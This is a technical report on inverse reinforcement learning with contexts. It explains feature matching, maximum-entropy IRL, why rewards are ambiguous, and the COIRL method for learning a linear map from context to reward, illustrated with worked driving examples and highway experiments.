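# Learning how rewards depend on context: inverse reinforcement learning in contextual MDPs and with inferred context variables

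## What a context is and what inverse reinforcement learning recovers

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a reward, a number that scores each situation, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. In IRL, the algorithm instead receives demonstrations, such as recordings of a person driving, and searches for a reward under which that driving scores well. IRL is appealing because rewards are hard to write by hand and a recovered reward lets a machine plan in situations that nobody demonstrated.

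Early IRL methods mostly assume one fixed goal, but real goals vary with circumstances, which are called contexts. For example, a physician may aim for a different blood pressure in a frail patient than in a young one, and a driver with a sleeping child in the back accepts a slower trip. Contextual methods learn one function, the reward mapping, that takes a context and returns a reward. The mapping is most useful in contexts that the demonstrations did not cover, so the main question about any of these methods is whether the mapping is accurate far from its training contexts or only between them.

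### Policies, values and features

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state after each action, a reward R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. For a driver, a state might record the lane, the speed and the distance to the nearest car. The transition probabilities, or dynamics, describe how the car and the traffic respond. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the average total discounted reward from following it.

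Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the reward a compact form that much later work kept. They described each state by a vector of features φ(s) and assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of them, R(s) = w · φ(s). The value of a policy then separates into two factors:

value(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ) ] = w · μ(π), where μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ].

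The vector μ(π) contains the policy's feature expectations, meaning the average discounted total of each feature the policy collects. It depends on the policy and the dynamics but not on the weights w, which encode all of the driver's preferences.

In a made-up example of this trade-off, the first feature equals 1 whenever the car travels fast, and the second equals 1 whenever it is dangerously close to another car. With γ = 0.9, a feature that is always on has a discounted sum of 10. A bold policy that is always fast, and too close half of the time, has feature expectations (10, 5). A careful policy that is fast 60% of the time and too close 10% of the time has (6, 1). A driver with weights (1, −0.5) values the bold policy at 7.5 and the careful one at 5.5. A driver with weights (1, −2) values them at 0 and 4, and so prefers the careful one. The preference switches when the second weight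 is −1.

### Two ways to recover a reward

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem as extracting a reward from observed, optimal behaviour. Abbeel and Ng had a more modest goal. They estimated the expert's feature expectations μ_E by averaging over demonstrations, then looked for a policy whose feature expectations lie within a small distance ε of μ_E. A policy's value is w · μ, where w is the reward's weight vector and μ is the policy's feature expectations, so the value of such a policy is within ε of the expert's for every w of length at most 1. This includes the true w, even though the algorithm never learns it.

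Abbeel and Ng's algorithm alternates between two steps. It first computes the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then solves the MDP for those weights and adds the resulting policy to the collection. The algorithm stops when the margin drops below ε, at which point some mixture of the collected policies performs within ε of the expert. They proved that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

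"Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tests its method on a simulated highway where the learner's car travels faster than all the others. One author drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" style that avoids collisions and prefers the right lane and a "nasty" style that hits as many cars as possible. Judged by eye, the learned policies reproduced every style. The learned reward weights mostly made sense, with collisions weighted −0.077 for the nice driver and +0.234 for the nasty one. But each style needed its own demonstration and its own run of the algorithm. Nothing learned from the nice driver carried over to the nasty one, and the output didn't describe a driver halfway between them. A mapping from context to reward is meant to make both possible.

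Feature matching leaves a loose end, because many policies, and many mixtures of policies, can share the same feature expectations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled the choice with the principle of maximum entropy: among all distributions over trajectories that match the expert's features, take the one that is otherwise as random as possible. When actions have certain outcomes, that distribution has a simple form. For a trajectory ζ with summed features f(ζ), and reward weights θ,

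P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) adds up the numerator over all trajectories so that the probabilities sum to 1. Two routes with equal reward are equally likely, and a better route is exponentially more likely than a worse one. The demonstrator no longer has to be perfect, since the model treats an occasional poor route as an unlikely event rather than a contradiction.

Fitting the model means choosing the θ that makes the demonstrations most probable. The gradient of the log-likelihood L, averaged over demonstrations, is

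∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ | θ) f(ζ),

the expert's average feature counts f̃ minus the counts that the current model predicts. If the expert spends less time close to other cars than the model does, the gradient step lowers the weight on closeness. At the optimum the two terms cancel, so the features match and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee carries over. To get the second term without listing every route, Ziebart and colleagues sweep backwards from the end states to compute action probabilities, then forwards to compute how often the model visits each state. A learner has to repeat this work at every gradient step, and the cost matters once contexts multiply.

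Ziebart and colleagues handled random outcomes by multiplying in the transition probabilities, an approximation that works when chance has little effect on behaviour. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that maximising the entropy of whole trajectories favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes, because that entropy includes the randomness of the environment as well as that of the driver's choices. The later "causal" version counts only the randomness of the choices. The two versions coincide when the dynamics are deterministic.

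The 2008 paper tested the method on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles on a road network with more than 300,000 states. The model was given the start and end of trips it had not seen, and its most likely route shared 78.8% of the distance with the real one on average, compared with 72.4% for a model that always predicts the fastest route. Each destination makes a slightly different MDP, but Ziebart and colleagues assumed that the weights on road type, speed and turns are the same for all destinations. They also fitted one reward to all the drivers together. Both assumptions look reasonable for taxis, but a contextual method would instead learn how the reward depends on context, such as the destination or the driver.

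Behavioural cloning trains a model by supervised learning to copy the demonstrator's action in each state, without recovering a reward. But the copied policy determines which states come next, so a small mistake takes the car somewhere the expert never went, where the model has no example to follow and its errors compound. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019) give this as the reason that cloning compares badly with IRL when demonstrations are few. Abbeel and Ng had seen the same pattern in a grid world, where their method approached the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than direct copying needed. Recovering a reward also makes it possible to plan again if the dynamics change but the goal does not, which a copied policy does not allow.

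### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

That last advantage depends on recovering the right reward, or one close enough, and behaviour alone never determines which reward is right. In the made-up example, a driver who picks the careful policy over the bold one shows only that the penalty on closeness exceeds 1, so it could be 1.1 or 50. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that the problem persists even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. Three cases show the extent of this reward ambiguity.

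The most extreme reward under which the demonstrations are optimal is zero everywhere. Every policy then collects the same total, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. An algorithm that required only that the demonstrations be optimal could return this reward and be formally correct. Abbeel and Ng's margin and Ziebart's likelihood both discourage this solution, the latter because a zero reward makes all routes equally likely.

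Positive rescaling is milder. Multiplying a reward by 10 multiplies every policy's value by 10, so the ranking of policies stays the same. If the expert is exactly optimal, the scale doesn't affect its behavior, so an observer can't recover it. Under the maximum-entropy model an observer can, because larger rewards make the expert more consistent. A route that is better by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely as its rival, and doubling the reward raises that ratio to about 7.4. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves more generally that a noisy expert's policy determines the scale when the noise level is known. The information about scale comes entirely from the assumed form of the expert's mistakes, and real drivers may err in other ways.

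Potential-based shaping survives even that assumption. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The added terms cancel in pairs along a trajectory. Over an infinite discounted trajectory with bounded Φ, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on the starting state and not on the driver's actions. If Φ is higher nearer the destination, R′ rewards the driver for progress, whereas R may reward only arrival, yet both produce the same driving. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that shaping and positive rescaling preserve the optimal policy, and that no other change is guaranteed to do so without further knowledge of the MDP.

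Since neither rescaling nor shaping changes the optimal policy, Gleave and Toyer regard both as safe to ignore. Rewards that agree on the demonstrated behaviour but disagree elsewhere, for instance in states the expert never visited, are more worrying. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* describes another ambiguity, which matters when the context changes. When an action has several possible outcomes, one can move reward from one outcome to another as long as the average stays the same. That average depends on the transition probabilities, so two rewards that are interchangeable on dry roads can lead to different driving on ice.

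### From one MDP to a family of them

Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, introduced the contextual MDP. It has a set of contexts C, a set of states S, a set of actions A, and a function M that maps each context c to an MDP:

M(c) = (S, A, pᶜ, rᶜ, π₀ᶜ).

Here pᶜ gives the transition probabilities in context c, rᶜ the reward, and π₀ᶜ the distribution of starting states. All contexts share the same states and actions. Hallak and colleagues had a small number of contexts in mind; *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information* (2017) uses a similar definition with a continuous context. Unlike the state, the context stays fixed throughout an episode. In medicine, for example, a patient's age and weight are part of the context, while heart rate and blood pressure are part of the state.

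IRL aims to recover rᶜ, the reward in context c. Belogolovsky and colleagues write it as f(c) · φ(s), where all contexts share the features φ and f maps the context to their weights. Their algorithm, COIRL, learns such a mapping from demonstrations in many contexts.

A context can change the reward or the dynamics. In the self-driving car example from *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the destination changes the reward, while the road surface changes the dynamics. Hallak and colleagues analysed a case where only the dynamics vary. Work on inferred contexts often lets the context change the reward and holds the dynamics constant, as in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019). A learner that confuses the two kinds of change can infer the wrong reward. For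 example, a driver who slows down on ice may have the same reward weights as before, but a learner that has no information about the ice will attribute the slower driving to a new dislike of speed.

The other difference is whether the learner observes the context. A passenger's stated destination and a patient's recorded age are observed contexts. When the context is observed, a learner with a good reward mapping can feed in a new value and act without any demonstration from the new context, which is zero-shot transfer. A latent context variable is one that the learner must infer. For example, a minute of weaving between lanes suggests that a driver is in a hurry. Hallak and colleagues' motivating case also had a latent context, since a website had to infer who its visitor was from the pages the visitor opened. With a latent context, the learner usually needs at least one demonstration from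 the new context to recover the reward there, so the transfer is few-shot. Yu and colleagues infer the context from a single demonstration using adversarial IRL, a sampling-based method related to maximum-entropy IRL.

Two simpler remedies would avoid a reward mapping. The first is to make the context part of the state and run ordinary IRL on the enlarged MDP. This is formally sound, and Kirk and colleagues define the contextual MDP this way. Hallak and colleagues object that the enlarged state space splits into disconnected parts, one for each context, with no transitions between them, and that the model generalises less well as a result. The approach also takes more computation, because IRL solves the MDP repeatedly as it adjusts the weights and, as Belogolovsky and colleagues point out, the size of the state space is multiplied by the number of contexts. A hundred contexts would turn the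 Pittsburgh road network's 300,000 states into 30 million. The construction also requires a finite list of contexts, which rules out treating age or urgency as continuous.

The second remedy is to fit one reward per context. Hallak and colleagues observe that with K contexts and plenty of data for each, one can simply learn K models. But the number of distinct contexts tends to grow with the data, since few patients share the same age, weight and history. Yu and colleagues add that learning each reward from scratch takes many demonstrations, and that it is impractical to demonstrate how to open every kind of door. The K rewards also provide no information about the reward in a new context.

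Averaging neighbouring rewards does not reliably fix this, because each fit has its own arbitrary scale. Suppose the driver's true weights are (1, −0.5) when alone and (1, −2) with a child on board, and the true weights halfway between the two contexts are the average, (1, −1.25), which favours the careful policy. The first fit could return (10, −5), which explains an optimal driver's behaviour just as well as (1, −0.5). If the second fit returns (1, −2), the average becomes (5.5, −3.5), which wrongly favours the bold policy even though each fit is perfect in its own context.

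Fitting a single mapping to many contexts together makes such accidents less likely, because demonstrations from intermediate contexts constrain the relative scales. This requires an assumption about the shape of the mapping, for example that the weights are linear in the context. Some such assumption is unavoidable because, as Kirk and colleagues remark, it is easy to construct contextual MDPs in which the training contexts provide no information about a new one.

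### Three meanings of "unseen context"

Reported success in unseen contexts can mean quite different things. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes interpolation, where the test contexts fall within the limits of the training contexts, from extrapolation, where they fall outside. Kirk and colleagues add an intermediate case, combinatorial interpolation, which this report calls recombination.

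Suppose a learner has watched a driver on two kinds of trip. On some, the driver was alone and between 0 and 20 minutes late. On the others, the driver had a child in the car and was always on time.

- Interpolation is success in a new context from the same range or distribution as the training contexts. The driver is alone and 12 minutes late, and the demonstrations happen to include 10 and 15 minutes but not 12.
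- Recombination is success in a context whose parts each occurred in training but never together. The driver is 15 minutes late with a child in the car. The demonstrations show what lateness does and what a child does, and leave open whether the two effects add up or whether the child overrides the hurry.
- Extrapolation is success outside the training range. The driver is alone and an hour late. Perhaps the appetite for risk keeps growing with every minute, or perhaps it levels off once the appointment is lost; demonstrations that stop at 20 minutes fit both.

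Every experiment in the following sections tests interpolation, extrapolation, or both, since a test can extrapolate along one dimension of the context while interpolating along another. Drawing new contexts at random from the training distribution tests interpolation, regardless of how many are drawn. Some contexts, such as the city in which someone drives, have no natural order, so no value lies between two others, and a new city counts as extrapolation.

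Kirk and colleagues expect difficulty to rise roughly in the order of the list, with new values of an unordered factor the hardest. They see no reason why a standard reinforcement-learning policy would act correctly on values outside its training range unless its designers build in prior knowledge or let it adapt as it runs. A mapping from contexts to rewards has some advantage, because the planner computes a new policy for each context and only the reward has to generalize. There was little evidence on this when they wrote, since only about a third of the benchmark environments in their survey varied the reward, and none varied the reward alone.

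## Learning a linear map from observed context to reward

Contextual IRL (COIRL) learns a mapping from context to reward in the easiest setting, where the learner sees the context and the mapping is linear. Belogolovsky and colleagues published the final version in *Machine Learning* in 2021. Because the mapping is linear, most of the method's properties have short proofs. An example with two features and two policies shows how the method learns and where it goes wrong.

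### The model

A context c is a list of d non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The set of such lists is the probability simplex, and its corners are the contexts with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The reward mapping is a matrix W with d rows, one for each entry of the context, and k columns, one for each state feature. The reward in context c is

R_c(s) = cᵀW φ(s),

so the reward weights cᵀW are a weighted average of the rows of W. With c = (0.8, 0.2), they are 80% of the first row plus 20% of the second. A quantity such as age fits this format after rescaling: a patient who is a fraction a of the way from the youngest age to the oldest gets the context (1 − a, a).

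The dynamics mix in the same way. Each corner i has its own transition probabilities Pᵢ, and the transition probabilities in context c are the average of the Pᵢ with weights cᵢ. Row i of W and Pᵢ define a base MDP, and every other context is a blend of the d base MDPs. This model comes from *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information*, which restricts contexts to the simplex because other weights could produce "probabilities" that are negative or don't add up to 1.

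*Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information* also gives a reason to accept such a rigid structure. If one assumes only that similar contexts have similar MDPs, the number of episodes in which a reinforcement learner performs badly can grow exponentially with the dimension of the context, and the paper proves that no algorithm avoids this. For linear mixtures, the number grows only polynomially.

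COIRL treats the features, contexts and dynamics as known and learns only the matrix W. When the dynamics are unknown, the user first estimates them from data and then treats the estimate as exact. The expert acts optimally in every context for the reward cᵀW*φ(s), where W* is the true matrix.

### The loss and its subgradient

For a candidate W, the learner computes the best policy in each context under the reward cᵀWφ(s). Write μ_learner for the feature expectations of that policy and μ_expert for those of the expert in the same context. The loss is

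L(W) = E_c[ cᵀW (μ_learner − μ_expert) ],

where E_c averages over contexts. It measures how far the learner's policy beats the expert's when the learner's own reward keeps the score. The learner's policy is optimal for that reward, so the loss is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the expert's policy is optimal for it too.

Planning makes this loss awkward to minimise. The optimal policy stays the same while W changes a little and then switches abruptly, so the loss has kinks where it has no derivative. It is nevertheless convex, which means that descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The shortest proof is one that Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, give for a more general problem. Write the loss as a maximum over policies:

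L(W) = E_c[ max_π cᵀW (μ^π − μ_expert) ].

For a fixed context and a fixed policy π, the expression inside the maximum is linear in W. A maximum of linear functions is convex, and so is an average of convex functions.

A convex function has subgradients even at its kinks. A subgradient is the slope of a plane that touches the function at one point and never rises above it. To find one here, fix W and the policies that are optimal for it, and consider any other matrix Z. The old policies are still available under Z, though perhaps no longer the best, so

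L(Z) ≥ E_c[ cᵀZ (μ_learner − μ_expert) ] = L(W) + ⟨Z − W, G⟩,

where ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and

G = E_c[ c (μ_learner − μ_expert)ᵀ ].

This G is the subgradient, an outer product whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th entry of the context c times the gap in feature j. If the learner collects more speed than the expert, a step against G lowers the weight on speed in every row, and lowers it most where the context entry is largest. Apart from the factor c, this is the same feature gap that maximum-entropy IRL uses to update its weights.

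The loss has an unwanted minimum at W = 0, where the reward is always zero and fits any behaviour. *Revisiting Online Learning Approach to Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Bao and Tsuchiya, 2025) discusses this problem for the same loss, which the inverse optimisation literature calls the suboptimality loss. The usual remedy is to restrict the learner to a set that doesn't contain zero. One of the two sets in COIRL does this by requiring the entries of W to be non-negative and add up to 1, which puts W on a simplex. No feature can then have a negative weight, and the designer must define each feature so that more of it is better.

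The other set is the ball of matrices whose squared entries add up to at most 1. It allows negative weights but also contains the zero matrix, which COIRL avoids by rescaling W to length 1 after each step. Neither method rules out every useless W, since a non-zero W could put all its weight on a feature that every policy collects equally.

### A worked example

In an example with two features, speed and safety, only two policies are worth considering. The fast policy has feature expectations (8, 3) and the careful one has (4, 9). The dynamics don't depend on the context, so these numbers are the same in every context. The true W is the identity matrix, so a driver with context (0.8, 0.2) puts weight 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on safety. For this driver, the fast policy is worth 7 and the careful one 5, so the expert drives fast.

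The learner starts with the rows of W swapped. In the context (0.8, 0.2) its weights are (0.2, 0.8), under which the careful policy scores 8 and the fast one 4. It therefore chooses the careful policy, and the loss is 8 − 4 = 4. The feature gap is (4, 9) − (8, 3) = (−4, 6), so the subgradient has rows (−3.2, 4.8) and (−0.8, 1.2). The table shows two steps of size 0.1 without projection, both in this context.

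| | Rows of W | Weights at (0.8, 0.2) | Learner's policy | Loss | Value lost under the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | (0.2, 0.8) | careful | 4.0 | 2 |
| After step 1 | (0.32, 0.52) and (1.08, −0.12) | (0.472, 0.392) | careful | 0.464 | 2 |
| After step 2 | (0.64, 0.04) and (1.16, −0.24) | (0.744, −0.016) | fast | 0 | 0 |

The first step removes 88% of the suboptimality loss without changing the learner's behaviour. Sakaue and colleagues therefore distinguish two losses. The suboptimality loss scores the expert's choice with the learner's reward, and the estimate loss scores the learner's choice with the true reward. A user cares about the estimate loss, but the learner can't compute it because it doesn't know the true reward. After the second step both losses are zero, even though the learned weight on safety is slightly negative and the true weight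 is 0.2.

In the context (0.2, 0.8), the expert drives carefully, since the careful policy is worth 8 and the fast one 4. The same learner has weights (1.056, −0.184) there and drives fast. Training has made the fit in this context worse, raising the loss from 2 before the first step to 5.328 after the second. Each update is an outer product with the training context (0.8, 0.2), whose entries are both positive, so each step pushed both rows of W towards speed, the second row a quarter as far as the first. But the second row already had all its weight on speed and needed to move towards safety.

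Demonstrations from the second context fix this. Two steps at (0.2, 0.8) and then one more at (0.8, 0.2) bring the loss to zero in both contexts. The rows of W are now (0.8, −0.2) and (0.6, 0.6). W is still not the identity, because more than one matrix fits the two contexts. The expert switches from careful to fast driving when the first entry of the context passes 0.6, but the learner switches at about 0.21. At (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the two training contexts, the learner therefore drives fast where the expert would be careful. Even to interpolate correctly, the learner needs training contexts near the point where the expert's behaviour changes.

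### Minimising the loss

Belogolovsky and colleagues analyse three kinds of algorithm. The main one is mirror descent, which generalises the steps in the example. It chooses the next W, within the allowed set, to minimise

⟨W, G_t⟩ + D(W, W_t) / α_t,

where G_t is the current subgradient, α_t the step size and D a measure of distance. The inner product pulls W downhill, and the distance term keeps it close to W_t. The choice of D and of the allowed set gives two versions.

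- Projected subgradient descent uses half the squared Euclidean distance on the ball of radius 1. It subtracts α_t G_t from W_t and rescales the result to length 1. After T steps, the average of all the matrices visited has a loss within order √(dk) / ((1 − γ)√T) of the minimum.
- Exponential weights uses relative entropy on the simplex. It multiplies each entry of W_t by exp(−α_t G_t(i)), where G_t(i) is the matching entry of the subgradient, and divides by the total. The corresponding rate is √(log dk) / ((1 − γ)√T).

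The number of steps needed for a given loss thus grows like dk for the ball and like log(dk) for the simplex. With 10 context entries and 100 features, dk is 1,000 and its logarithm is about 7. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of exponential weights. The entries of W must add up to 1, so if many of them matter, each is small. All rewards are then small too, and the same loss is a larger share of them. Exponential weights do have a real advantage when only a few entries of W matter.

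The rate for the ball has a different weakness. Zero belongs to the ball and has zero loss, so a bound on the loss alone doesn't exclude a useless answer. What helps is an identity that Sakaue and colleagues trace to earlier work on online learning. In COIRL's notation, the suboptimality loss and the estimate loss in one context add up to

cᵀ(W − W*)(μ_learner − μ_expert),

and the sum of these terms over all rounds is exactly what the standard analysis of descent keeps small. So the value that the learner loses under the true reward also shrinks like 1/√T, on average over the rounds. A learner stuck at zero couldn't achieve that. This applies to the policies used along the way rather than to the averaged matrix at the end. Strictly, it also assumes a true projection, which leaves a matrix inside the ball alone, whereas the published update rescales it every time.

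A real expert can demonstrate behavior but can't state its feature expectations. Mirror descent still works, because it converges at the same rate when the learner replaces G_t with a noisy estimate that is correct on average. The discounted feature total of a single demonstration is such an estimate, so one trajectory per context is enough. The trajectory should in principle be infinite, but cutting it off after log(1/ε_H) / (1 − γ) steps adds only about ε_H to the final loss. With γ = 0.9 and ε_H = 0.01, that is 46 steps.

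Evolution strategies estimate the slope of the loss without the subgradient formula. The algorithm perturbs W in many random directions, computes the loss at each perturbed matrix, and combines the results. Its guarantee is weaker than mirror descent's, and each evaluation of the loss requires solving MDPs. In Belogolovsky and colleagues' driving tests, a single step used 250 or 500 perturbations to adjust a matrix of nine numbers.

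The ellipsoid method works by elimination. The learner maintains an ellipsoid in the space of matrices that is certain to contain W*, and uses its centre W_t as the current guess. In each round a context arrives, the learner acts optimally for W_t, and the expert checks whether the learner's policy is within ε of the best. If it is, nothing changes. If it isn't, the expert reveals μ_expert. Under W* the expert's policy beats the learner's by more than ε, while under W_t it doesn't beat it at all. Subtracting one statement from the other gives

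⟨W* − W_t, c (μ_expert − μ_learner)ᵀ⟩ > ε.

W* therefore lies on a known side of a plane through the ellipsoid's centre. The learner discards the half on the other side and computes the smallest ellipsoid that contains the remaining half. The new ellipsoid's volume is at most exp(−1/(2(dk + 1))) times that of the old one.

This shrinking has to end. If every entry of a matrix is within (1 − γ)ε/2k of the matching entry of W*, the two matrices value all policies so similarly that no cut can separate them. A small box around W* thus survives every cut, and its volume limits the number of cuts. The learner makes at most

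2dk(dk + 1) log( 4k√(dk) / ((1 − γ)ε) )

mistakes, where a mistake is a round in which its policy is more than ε worse than the expert's. The bound holds even if an adversary picks the contexts. It is also loose: for a matrix of nine numbers, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it allows about 1,470 mistakes.

The bound's logarithmic dependence on ε is much better than the 1/ε² steps that mirror descent needs, but it requires an expert who supervises every round and reports exact feature expectations. Belogolovsky and colleagues also analyse a practical version, in which the expert flags individual bad actions and demonstrates what to do from that state on. The learner averages many such demonstrations before each cut. This version allows for experts whose priorities differ slightly from one another, but its bound again grows like 1/ε².

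Later theory has improved on these guarantees. *Contextual Inverse Optimization* (2021) shows that IRL with a new, known MDP in every round is a case of inverse linear optimisation, where a learner infers a linear objective from the choices that maximise it. COIRL is also a case of this problem once W is written as a single list of n = dk weights. Sakaue and colleagues give an algorithm whose total lost value over T rounds grows like n ln T, compared with √T for plain descent, and whose running time per round doesn't grow with T. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a total loss below order n. If the expert is imperfect, the algorithm's bound gains a term that grows with the square root of the expert's total shortfall.

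*Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (Kitaoka, 2026) removes the dependence on T under an extra condition, so the number of mistakes has a finite limit however long learning continues. The condition is that some set of weights, not necessarily the true one, makes the expert's choice better than every alternative by at least a fixed margin in every round. This can easily fail when contexts vary continuously. In the worked example, the expert changes policy at (0.6, 0.4). For any W, the learned advantage of the fast policy varies smoothly with the context, so it can't jump from below minus the margin to above plus the margin at that point. The condition holds if the contexts are all at least some fixed distance from the switch. The ellipsoid bound needs no margin because it doesn't count mistakes smaller than ε.

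### Acting in a new context without planning again

A learned W immediately gives the reward in a new context, but the learner must still solve an MDP to act on it, and there may not be time. Belogolovsky and colleagues therefore reuse the policies from training. When the dynamics are the same in all contexts, they use generalised policy improvement, which Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) developed in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* for tasks that differ only in their reward.

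For each solved context c_j, the learner stores the policy π_j and its "successor features" ψ_j(s, a), which are the feature expectations of taking action a in state s and following π_j afterwards. They don't involve the reward, so they remain valid in a new context c, where the value of taking a and then following π_j is cᵀW ψ_j(s, a). In each state, the learner computes this value for every action and stored policy and takes the action with the highest value.

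Barreto and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy from every starting state. It can also be strictly better than all of them. For example, if one stored policy handles heavy traffic well and another handles the open road well, the resulting policy can switch to whichever is better at the moment. If the stored values are wrong by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ).

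How far the new policy falls short of the best one depends on the distance to the nearest solved context:

V_best − V_reused ≤ (2φ_max / (1 − γ)) · min_j ‖c − c_j‖_∞.

Here ‖c − c_j‖_∞ is the largest difference between matching entries of the two contexts, and φ_max is the largest sum of the absolute entries of Wφ(s) in any state. Moving from c_j to c changes the reward in any state by at most φ_max‖c − c_j‖_∞, so it changes a policy's total discounted reward by at most 1/(1 − γ) times that amount. The bound has a factor of 2 because the total for the stored policy can fall by this much while the total for the best policy rises by as much.

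In the worked example, with γ = 0.9 and features between 0 and 1, the bound is 40 times the distance. No policy there can have a value above 10, so the bound is informative only within a distance of 0.25. Reusing the fast policy from context (0.8, 0.2) in context (0.2, 0.8) loses 4 in value, while the bound is 24. To guarantee a loss below 0.4, the learner needs a solved context within 0.01. This requires a few dozen stored policies when the context has two entries, but the number grows exponentially with the number of entries.

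If the dynamics also depend on the context, the stored successor features are no longer valid. The learner can still use the policy of the nearest solved context unchanged, or start planning from it. The bound for this is

V_best − V_reused ≤ (2(φ_max + γ d V_max) / (γ(1 − γ))) · ‖c − c_j‖_∞,

where V_max is the largest optimal value in any context and state. The added term covers the change in the transition probabilities.

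Both bounds cover error from planning, not from learning W, because they compare the reused policy with the best policy for the same W. After two steps of the worked example, generalised policy improvement at (0.2, 0.8) would produce a good policy for the wrong reward.

### Why the guarantees concern interpolation

COIRL's loss is an average over the distribution of training contexts, so a small loss implies good behaviour in new contexts from that distribution. On the simplex, each of those contexts is a mixture of the same d base MDPs. The theory doesn't cover contexts outside the simplex, such as (1.2, −0.2) for a driver with more than the maximum urgency, or the context of a patient older than the oldest age used for rescaling. The reward formula would still return a number for such contexts, but the blended transition probabilities could be negative.

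A milder kind of extrapolation is still possible inside the simplex when the training contexts cover only part of it. *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information* points out that if the learner observes transitions and rewards directly, linearity makes its predictions accurate for any new context in the span of the old ones, meaning any context that is a weighted sum of them. Given enough data from contexts (0.8, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.3), for example, the learner could predict transitions and rewards for every context from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

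Demonstrations contain much less information. If an expert drives fast at (0.8, 0.2) and at (0.7, 0.3), the learner can infer only that the fast policy is better in both contexts, and many matrices satisfy that condition. In the worked example, the training contexts spanned the context space, but the learner still made mistakes between them. COIRL therefore needs good coverage of the simplex, and the transfer bounds require the same coverage for the stored policies.

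The linear form also fixes how priorities combine. Halfway between two corners, the reward weights are the average of the two rows. If a sleeping child cancels a driver's hurry instead of diluting it, a mapping linear in those two traits can't represent this, however many demonstrations it is trained on. A designer could add a context entry for the combination, but only if they already suspect the interaction.

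### Tests on a grid and a highway

Belogolovsky and colleagues first compared COIRL with adding the context to the state and running ordinary IRL. The agent moves up, down, left or right on a 3-by-4 grid, and when it leaves one edge it reappears at the opposite one. Each square is its own feature, and the context is a list of 12 numbers that describes which squares the agent prefers. For ordinary IRL, they ran a simplified variant of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm on the enlarged MDP, which has 12 states for every context.

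The time per iteration grew with the number of contexts for the ordinary method and stayed constant for COIRL. This measure favours COIRL, because each of its steps deals with one sampled context while each iteration of the ordinary method solves all of them. But Belogolovsky and colleagues also plotted the value of the learned policies on 100 test contexts against total running time, and COIRL reached a higher value for every number of training contexts. Once it had converged, the ordinary method matched the expert's individual actions more often, though the gap narrowed as contexts were added.

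The driving experiment is a better test of the mapping itself. The learner drives a car on a three-lane highway, can leave the road, and encounters one slower car at a time. It picks one of three speeds at the start and afterwards only steers. There are 1,531 states, made up of the starting state and every combination of 17 horizontal positions, three speeds, three lanes for the other car and ten distances to it. The features are the speed, a collision feature (0 in a collision, 0.5 otherwise) and a road feature (0.5 on the road, 0 off it).

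The context sets the driver's priorities. An ambulance should be fast and avoid collisions but may leave the road, while a bus should avoid both collisions and driving off the road. In one set of experiments the true matrix, before normalisation, was:

| Row of W* | Speed | No collision | On the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | −0.75 |

The weights in the first row would suit a very cautious bus driver. Those in the second row reward collisions, and those in the third would suit an ambulance driver, except that they reward being off the road. Averaging the three rows gives weights of about (0.08, 0.25, 0.33), so a driver whose context is at the centre of the simplex avoids collisions and stays on the road. Belogolovsky and colleagues intended the best behaviour to change a good deal from one context to another, to make generalisation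 harder.

They used this matrix to compare the ellipsoid method with projected subgradient descent and evolution strategies. An expert checked the learner's policy in each new context and gave a demonstration only if the policy wasn't good enough. They evaluated each learner on 80 unseen contexts and averaged the results over five training sequences. All three methods eventually matched the expert's value on the test contexts. The ellipsoid method needed the most demonstrations, although in theory it should need the fewest. One reason is that it uses each demonstration for a single cut, while the descent methods reused old demonstrations until they converged. The theoretical rates for descent don't cover this reuse.

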